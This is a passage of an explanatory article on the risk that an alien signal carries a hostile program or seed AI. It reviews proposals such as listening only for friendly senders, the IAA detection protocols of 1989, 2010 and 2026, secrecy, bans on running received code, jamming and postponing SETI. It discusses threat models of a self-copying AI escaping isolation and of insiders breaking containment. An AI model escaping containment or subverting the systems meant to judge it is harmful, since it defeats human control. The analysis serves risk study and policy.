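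Christiano made a related argument that if humans are likely to build an AI they cannot control, an alien program might be a desperate "hail Mary". It might be just as bad as our own AI, but it might also serve its makers' values. Christiano thinks we should be happy with that outcome, because we could just as easily have been born as those aliens. This is a claim about what is good for the universe, and it could be true even if no humans survived. Barnett expects humans to succeed reasonably well in controlling AI, which would make the gamble unnecessary.

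### Can we listen only to friendly senders?

In *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Borisenko (2026) calls benevolent civilisations the optimal and secure target for contact and proposes to avoid the problem by searching only for them. Borisenko argues that a planet that settles other star systems soon loses control of its colonies, some of which may become stronger than the planet itself. It can survive only by cooperating with its neighbours, who can together defeat any aggressor. Borisenko concludes that cooperative civilisations come to dominate the galaxy and that hostile ones are rare. In this account, cooperative civilisations must be strictly honest for their network to work, because they cannot visit one another to check what they are told.

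Borisenko expects such civilisations to have spread so widely that one almost certainly exists within 100 light-years, among about 1,000 candidate stars. It would signal with a 1,030-nanometre infrared laser for about a day at a time, perhaps once a decade. It would then send instructions for replying, possibly with data on how young civilisations tend to fail.

Collective defence is a fair reason to doubt that conquerors run the galaxy. But a telescope can select signals only by wavelength, and a hostile civilisation can build the same laser as a friendly one. A friendly majority also does not help much if it is nearly always silent. Suppose that 99 friendly civilisations each signal for one day a decade and one attacker signals all the time. An astronomer who points a telescope at a random one of their 100 stars at a random moment is about 37 times as likely to detect the attacker as a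 friendly sender.

The argument about honesty is also weaker for newcomers. Members of a network who deal with one another for millions of years can punish a liar, but humans would have no way to check the first message they received. The rare dangerous civilisations that Borisenko describes either attack first out of fear or expand carelessly, and neither kind is trying to get others to run a program on their computers. Baum and colleagues also mention that a benevolent civilisation might lose control of its own AI.

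The short distance is slightly reassuring, since Turchin expects attackers to use messages mainly where ships cannot easily go. But a nearby planet that had already run a self-copying program would be transmitting from the same distance as the friendly civilisations Borisenko proposes. Borisenko also accepts that even 1,000 years of unsuccessful searching would not rule them out, so the theory is very hard to test and a poor basis for trusting an unknown program.

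### Deciding without measurements

Alan Penny, an astronomer at the University of St Andrews, accepted in 2012 that listening might be dangerous. According to Turchin, Penny concluded that there was no reason to stop, because nobody can determine how likely the danger is. The programme of a workshop by METI International (2017) lists a talk by Penny on the dangers of doing SETI and of not doing METI.

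Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, tries to prove a similar claim about METI. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Haqq-Misra imagines a machine that examines all the evidence and decides whether contact would be good or bad for us, and a second machine that stops only if the first reaches an answer. Whether we can know if contact would be good or bad then depends on whether a program stops, so Haqq-Misra concludes that the question is undecidable.

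The proof fails because a question can be restated in terms of a program that stops and still be decidable. The same steps would "prove" that nobody can decide whether 7 is a prime number. Haqq-Misra would have to show the reverse, that an answer about aliens would let us solve Turing's problem for every program.

The informal version of the claim, that nobody can be certain how contact would turn out before it happens, is much more plausible. Haqq-Misra therefore offers three policies for METI. We can assume contact would be harmful and not transmit, assume it would be beneficial and transmit, or treat its expected value as zero until a search or a transmission succeeds. But people make decisions without certainty all the time. They can also learn about some of the conditions for a SETI attack before contact, such as how small a self-improving program can be, how well isolation works and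 how fast spacecraft can travel.

The usual way to decide under uncertainty is to multiply the size of each outcome by its probability. With about 8 billion people alive, Barnett's figure gives 8 to 16 million expected deaths, which would justify a large effort. A risk of a trillionth of a per cent gives less than 0.0001 expected deaths, which would justify almost nothing. Both probabilities are guesses, and the policy depends on which one is used.

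Applied strictly, this method would justify far too much spending. It would be worth spending as much to reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 8 billion as a government normally spends to save one life. Nobody can estimate a risk like this so precisely, so it would be hard to refuse money for any catastrophe that somebody could describe. Yudkowsky called this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an unarmed mugger who threatens harm so great that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over the money. The method would also have to count the tiny chance that a message we ignored would have saved us, and nobody knows whether that is larger than the chance of an attack. A contributor to *X-risks of SETI and METI?* worried that journalists would confuse a possible threat to human survival with a substantial one.

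Still, the risk of a SETI attack is not necessarily tiny just because nobody has measured it, and it would rise abruptly if a message arrived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a message containing a program ever reaches us, and a 1 in 10 chance that it then destroys us. The risk today is 1 in 10,000, but it would become 1 in 10 on the day astronomers confirmed such a message.

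People can therefore decide what to do about the second number without settling the first. If we gave up SETI, we would lose its benefits now to avoid a message that may never come. A rule against running alien programs would have little downside until there was a program to run, and by then the risk would no longer be tiny.

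## Precautions proposed and rules in force

SETI researchers have had written rules for handling a detection since 1989. The rules deal mainly with false alarms, openness and hasty replies, and were not designed to stop a hostile program. They come from the International Academy of Astronautics, an independent organisation based in Paris, whose SETI Committee has revised them twice.

### From 1989 to 2026

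The first version was the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989). Institutions and individuals could become parties to it. A party that thought it had found a signal was to tell the other parties first, so that they could check it. It would then inform astronomers everywhere, the Secretary-General of the United Nations and seven international bodies, which would also receive the recordings. A companion text from 1995, the academy's *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, proposed that states use the UN's committee on outer space to discuss any message to aliens.

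The committee unanimously adopted a shorter version in Prague on 30 September 2010. The text, which appears in the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection*, was the first to mention a signal's information content. The SETI League (2010) was the first organisation to sign it, but acknowledged that it was not binding.

The current rules are the academy's *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June. They cover any sign of alien technology, not just radio signals.

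| | 1989 | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Other parties try to confirm the signal | More than one facility or organisation | Ideally several facilities and organisations, with different instruments |
| Information content | No specific mention, but recordings go to scientists | In the report | In the report, with the underlying data |
| Storage | Permanent | Permanent | At least two archives in different places |
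| Reply | None before international consultations | None before seeking the consent of a body such as the UN | None until consultations through the UN and similar bodies are over |
| Signatories | Yes | Yes | No |

### What the rules would do with a dangerous message

Under the 2026 rules, astronomers who find a signal containing a program may stay silent while they check whether it is real. Once they and the other investigators agree that it is, they should promptly tell the public, other scientists and the UN. Their peer-reviewed report should include any content they have found, and the archives should be open to scientists for further analysis.

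These steps protect very well against hoaxes, mistakes and lost data. But astronomers who followed them exactly would publish the alien program, giving a copy to every group that might be tempted to run it.

Under the declaration, scientists should protect the evidence of a detection with tamper-proof records and "precautionary protocols", a term it does not define. In context, the term refers to protecting the evidence from people rather than guarding against anything harmful in it. A clause on archiving also calls for "safe" handling of data. Neither passage mentions quarantine, though a future committee could interpret either to include it.

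The rule against replying is the strictest in the document, but it would do little to stop a SETI attack, because a program running on Earth does not need anyone to answer its makers. The rule might not stop people from passing on a self-copying message either, since sending the message to other stars may not count as a reply to its sender.

The 2026 declaration has no rule against running received code. It is also voluntary, and Cooper's *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* (2026) points out that the declaration has no legal standing to forbid anything.

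### How the committee wrote the update

*SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the process. A task group began work in 2022 and presented a draft in Milan in 2024. About 15 per cent of the committee's members commented on it the following spring. In August 2025 the group sent a new draft to more than 350 people, including early-career researchers and experts in space law, and received 30 responses. According to the academy's press release (International Academy of Astronautics, 2026), the update "involved more than 350" researchers and practitioners, which may overstate participation given the number of responses.

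The task group also decided that nobody should sign the new declaration, because it wanted the whole SETI community to regard the rules as its own. The wording on replies changed from draft to draft and was still under discussion in autumn 2025. Garrett and colleagues mention no similar debate about dangerous content. The committee approved the text in a vote held in December 2025 and January 2026. *A New Version of the SETI Protocols* (Denning, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) describes the approval rate as very high.

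The declaration is short by design, and the committee plans to add best-practice guidelines and a code of conduct. Researchers presented draft guidelines on public communication and on the safety of scientists in October 2026. Garrett wants further guidance on signals with recoverable content, and offers questions for it to answer:

- Should scientists confirm a signal and decide how to handle its content as two separate steps?
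- How should they recognise and announce that an apparent beacon contains information, and what should they do in the meantime?
- How can they stay open if the content is exploitable and powerful outsiders are secretive?
- What evidence should a claimed decoding need, especially if an AI produced it?
- How should they respond to rival interpretations and misinformation?
- How can they protect the public interest if someone tries to monopolise the content?

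The first question matters most for a SETI attack, because separating the two decisions would create a moment when somebody could object. None of the questions is directly about who, if anyone, may run an alien program, though Garrett does list running instructions that nobody understands as a speculative risk. A possible model is the oversight of dual-use research (work that could be used for good or harm), in which reviewers weigh a project's risks in advance.

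This guidance is worth writing early because a program might already be on the internet by the time the UN pays attention. Douglas Vakoch, the president of METI International, says in *SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'* (Boyle, 2026) that the UN has so far refused to make the subject a priority and will pay attention only after a detection.

### Keeping the signal secret

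Turchin proposes almost the opposite of the academy's rules. Only the discoverers and a small group of trustees would know exactly where the signal came from. Nobody would publish the message in full, give it to other institutions or store it on an internet-connected computer.

The storage rule is easy to defend because scientists can study a file on a disconnected computer. Keeping the source secret is harder to reconcile with verification, because every observatory that helps confirm the signal has to know where to look. Few outsiders would also believe a claim that only a handful of trustees had checked.

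Astronomers have some experience of keeping a possible signal secret. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a Cambridge student working on a survey of quasars, found radio pulses so regular that her group half-jokingly called the source LGM, for "little green men". It was the first known pulsar, a spinning remnant of a dead star. Alan Penny's *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars* (2013) describes how closely the group guarded the news. Malcolm Longair, who had the office next to Bell's supervisor, Antony Hewish, heard nothing until a seminar on 20 February 1968. Even so, one person who had sworn secrecy told somebody else.

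Martin Ryle, who led the observatory, later said that Earth's own history was a reason to avoid contact with higher civilisations. The secrecy lasted nearly three months after Bell first saw the pulses, in an age without email. More recently, *The Guardian* reported a candidate signal called BLC-1, which turned out to be interference, before the scientific analysis appeared in *Nature*. It therefore seems realistic to keep a detection secret for weeks, but not for years.

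Once the signal's position and frequency are public, its strength determines who can record the message. Turchin suggests that dishes of 1 to 3 metres might be enough for a powerful signal. Amateurs might also be able to record a message sent over Carrigan's link, which needs an Arecibo-sized dish to receive 100,000 bits per second. A 3-metre dish has about one ten-thousandth of Arecibo's area, and at best its owner could make up for this by adding together 10,000 repetitions of the message. A 300-kilobyte program takes 24 seconds to send, so this would take just under three days. A one-gigabyte program takes 22 hours to send, so it would take about 25 years. Secrecy about the content could therefore keep a large program from amateurs for a long time, but it would be least useful against a small seed AI that almost any computer could run.

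In 2022, Barnett doubted that many people would accept a ban on SETI and instead proposed reviewing candidate signals so that a malicious one would not become public immediately after its discovery. He also hoped that a respected academic would write a careful paper on how to handle alien signals, which might persuade SETI organisations to change their rules.

This is the most practical form of secrecy because it requires a delay, not permanent silence. The academy's rules already provide a suitable time for that delay, since other scientists are supposed to review the verification report. Reviewers currently have to judge only whether the signal is real. The committee could also ask them to check for programs and building instructions, and to hold back that part of the report while experts examined it. The review would work best if the message was too faint for most telescopes to detect.

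### Forbidding people to run it

Turchin's next proposed defence is a rule against running any program or building any device described in a message. It targets the step in the attack where people still have a choice, and would leave scientists free to confirm the signal, publish the discovery and study the text.

He would also forbid people to follow "any instructions" in a message, but this wording is too broad, because a message that teaches its own language consists largely of instructions. Someone who solved one of McConnell's puzzles and used the answer to read the next page would arguably break the rule. Scientists would probably ignore a ban that made the message impossible to read.

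A reader of McConnell's essay suggested a better way to divide a message. If it contains both compressed and uncompressed material, people can read only the uncompressed part. They would see pictures and plain text without running the sender's decompression program. They might miss most of the content, but they could return to it later.

The same reader thought that an isolated computer would keep an alien program from escaping, and that amateurs should therefore not take part in decoding. McConnell, by contrast, thinks that outsiders may make the most important contributions, which they could not do if they were excluded. The reader worried most about insiders who deliberately break containment, citing the scientists who passed nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union for reasons they considered noble.

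A declaration by astronomers could not stop such a person, or a government or company that wanted to run the program, but it would have some effect on everyone else. Universities and observatories could make the rule a condition of access to their data, and a scientist tempted to run the program would know that colleagues had already considered and rejected the idea. The planned code of conduct would be an obvious place for the rule.

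### Jamming and destruction

If the message is already known to be dangerous, Turchin would prohibit people from downloading it again and use a satellite to jam the signal. The jammer would need little power because it would be much closer than the sender. By a rough calculation, a geostationary satellite spreading 100 watts over the visible part of the Earth would put about as much power into Carrigan's receiver as a message from 50 light-years away, even if the antenna were not pointed at the satellite.

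Jamming the signal would reveal its frequency to everyone. An array of antennas can cancel much of the interference from a known direction, and jamming doesn't affect copies people have already made. All three of the academy's declarations call instead for an international agreement to keep the signal's frequency free of interference. Turchin would also ban possession of equipment that could receive the message. If a dish of 1 to 3 metres were enough, the ban would cover much satellite television equipment, and no government is likely to enforce such a ban for long.

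Hippke and Learned consider destroying any message too complex to print and read. They think people unwilling to take any risk would have to do this, although they themselves favour reading it. Destruction works only if the message arrived once, at one observatory. If it keeps repeating, anyone else can still record it, and the scientists who destroyed their copy can no longer study it or warn others about it.

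People could store the message without running it, although Hippke and Learned treat destroying it and taking the risk as the only two choices. A recording on a disconnected disk in a vault is harmless until somebody uses it. Storage is not quite as safe as destruction, because someone might steal the recording or change the policy, but it preserves the evidence and would let later generations study it again with better tools.

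### One search, or none for now

Turchin also suggests concentrating all SETI research in one centre, or postponing it until humans have a superintelligent AI that could act as an antivirus. Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, told him that postponement would not work and that a single international programme would have a better chance of enforcing strict rules. A single programme would reduce the number of groups with early access to a message. But private donors, universities and amateurs already run their own searches, and a central body could not stop them from receiving radio waves. Governments might also suspect the host country of withholding information.

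Turchin thinks a postponement is unlikely because SETI has too many enthusiastic, independent groups. In 2018 he expected that a postponement, if agreed, would last only a few decades. By late 2026, part of what he wanted to wait for has arrived. The best AI systems can read and write large programs, find security flaws in them and produce mathematical proofs that a computer can check. With their help, experts could translate an alien program into readable form. They might also prove that a small one, such as a decompression routine, does nothing except write its output.

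A seed AI would be much harder to inspect, because its behavior depends on what it learns once it is running. McConnell compares it to our own machine-learning systems, which learn from examples and behave like black boxes. Five years after his essay, developers still cannot reliably predict how a new model will behave in unfamiliar situations, even though they trained it and can test it freely. Inspectors of an alien AI would know nothing about its training and could test it only by running it.

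Turchin adds that our AI might fall victim to an alien one that has developed for millions of years. That seems unlikely while the alien program is only a file, because a distant sender cannot hack a computer it knows nothing about. The danger is greater if the inspectors run the program and let it interact with the AI that is supposed to judge it. The AI of late 2026 would make a careful reading of simple code much more practical, but it is not the antivirus Turchin had in mind. It also makes decoding easier for people who do not intend to be careful.

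Even stopping SETI entirely would not prevent a detection. Garrett told Cooper that the discoverer will more than likely be an astronomer who finds an anomaly while looking for something else. Bell was not looking for aliens in 1967, and large surveys such as the one at the Rubin Observatory in Chile now collect huge amounts of data for ordinary research. Turchin agrees that astronomers studying galaxies would probably be the first to notice a signal from another galaxy. An ordinary survey might record only the beacon, but someone would soon point a better instrument at it.

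Stopping SETI could make matters worse. It would protect us only from signals that nobody but a SETI researcher would find. Other astronomers could still detect a signal, and they would have nobody experienced to call, because the people who study how to handle a detection are mostly in or near the SETI community. Garrett already worries that an astronomer who has never heard of the protocols might announce a find on social media before anyone has checked it.

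### What humans should send

The 2026 declaration does not cover messages that humans send before a detection, so it gives no advice on what to put in them. Hippke and Learned's rule, which allows plain text, pictures and music but no code, would fill that gap. Any civilisation that shares their doubts about decontaminating messages could then read ours without trusting us.

In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Let Humanity Talk to Alien Civilizations*, Franck Marchis of the SETI Institute and Ignacio López-Francos, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, instead recommend transmitting a large language model. It could answer questions about humanity, so the aliens would not have to wait years or centuries for each reply. Their example, Llama-3-70B, takes up about 130 gigabytes and would take some 330 years to send at 100 bits per second. They suggest compressing it to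 a few gigabytes without losing performance, but its 70 billion parameters would fill almost nine gigabytes even at one bit each. At a more realistic four bits each, the transmission would take nearly 90 years.

Marchis and López-Francos call sending an AI to aliens potentially risky because unfriendly aliens could misuse the information. They do not discuss the risk to the aliens, who would receive the AI from strangers along with an assurance that it was friendly. A cautious civilisation might delete it and would have good reason to distrust the rest of our message.

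Leaving out code rules out compression, which makes detailed pictures much slower to send. At 100 bits per second, McConnell's photograph of the Earth would take 25 days to send uncompressed, compared with about nine hours as a low-quality JPEG. Even uncompressed, a black-and-white drawing of a million pixels would take less than three hours, and a million characters of plain text would take about a day.
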